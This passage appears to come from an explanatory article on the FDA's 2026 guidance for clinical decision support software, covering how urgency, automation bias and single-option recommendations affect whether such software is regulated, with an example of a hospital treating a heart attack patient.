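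The small hospital's system is a medical device because it reads an electrocardiogram, regardless of how its screen is designed. But a program that proposed a treatment from a doctor's written report of the tracing might qualify for the exemption. The guidance allows for products that combine device and non-device functions, so a company's product could have a regulated diagnosis and an unregulated treatment proposal, even though the proposal is the dangerous part for this patient.

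Urgency might prevent that. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance dropped most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. The FDA will now consider urgency and the level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. One passage still excludes time-critical software, possibly by oversight, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* interprets the guidance as keeping such software under regulation. It also says the FDA is concerned that automation bias is a particular risk when time is short.

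Under the guidance, the FDA is more lenient toward software that offers only one option. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A clot-dissolving drug can look like the only appropriate option for a patient who is having a heart attack three hours from the nearest heart unit, if nobody has read the line about the patient's brain bleed.
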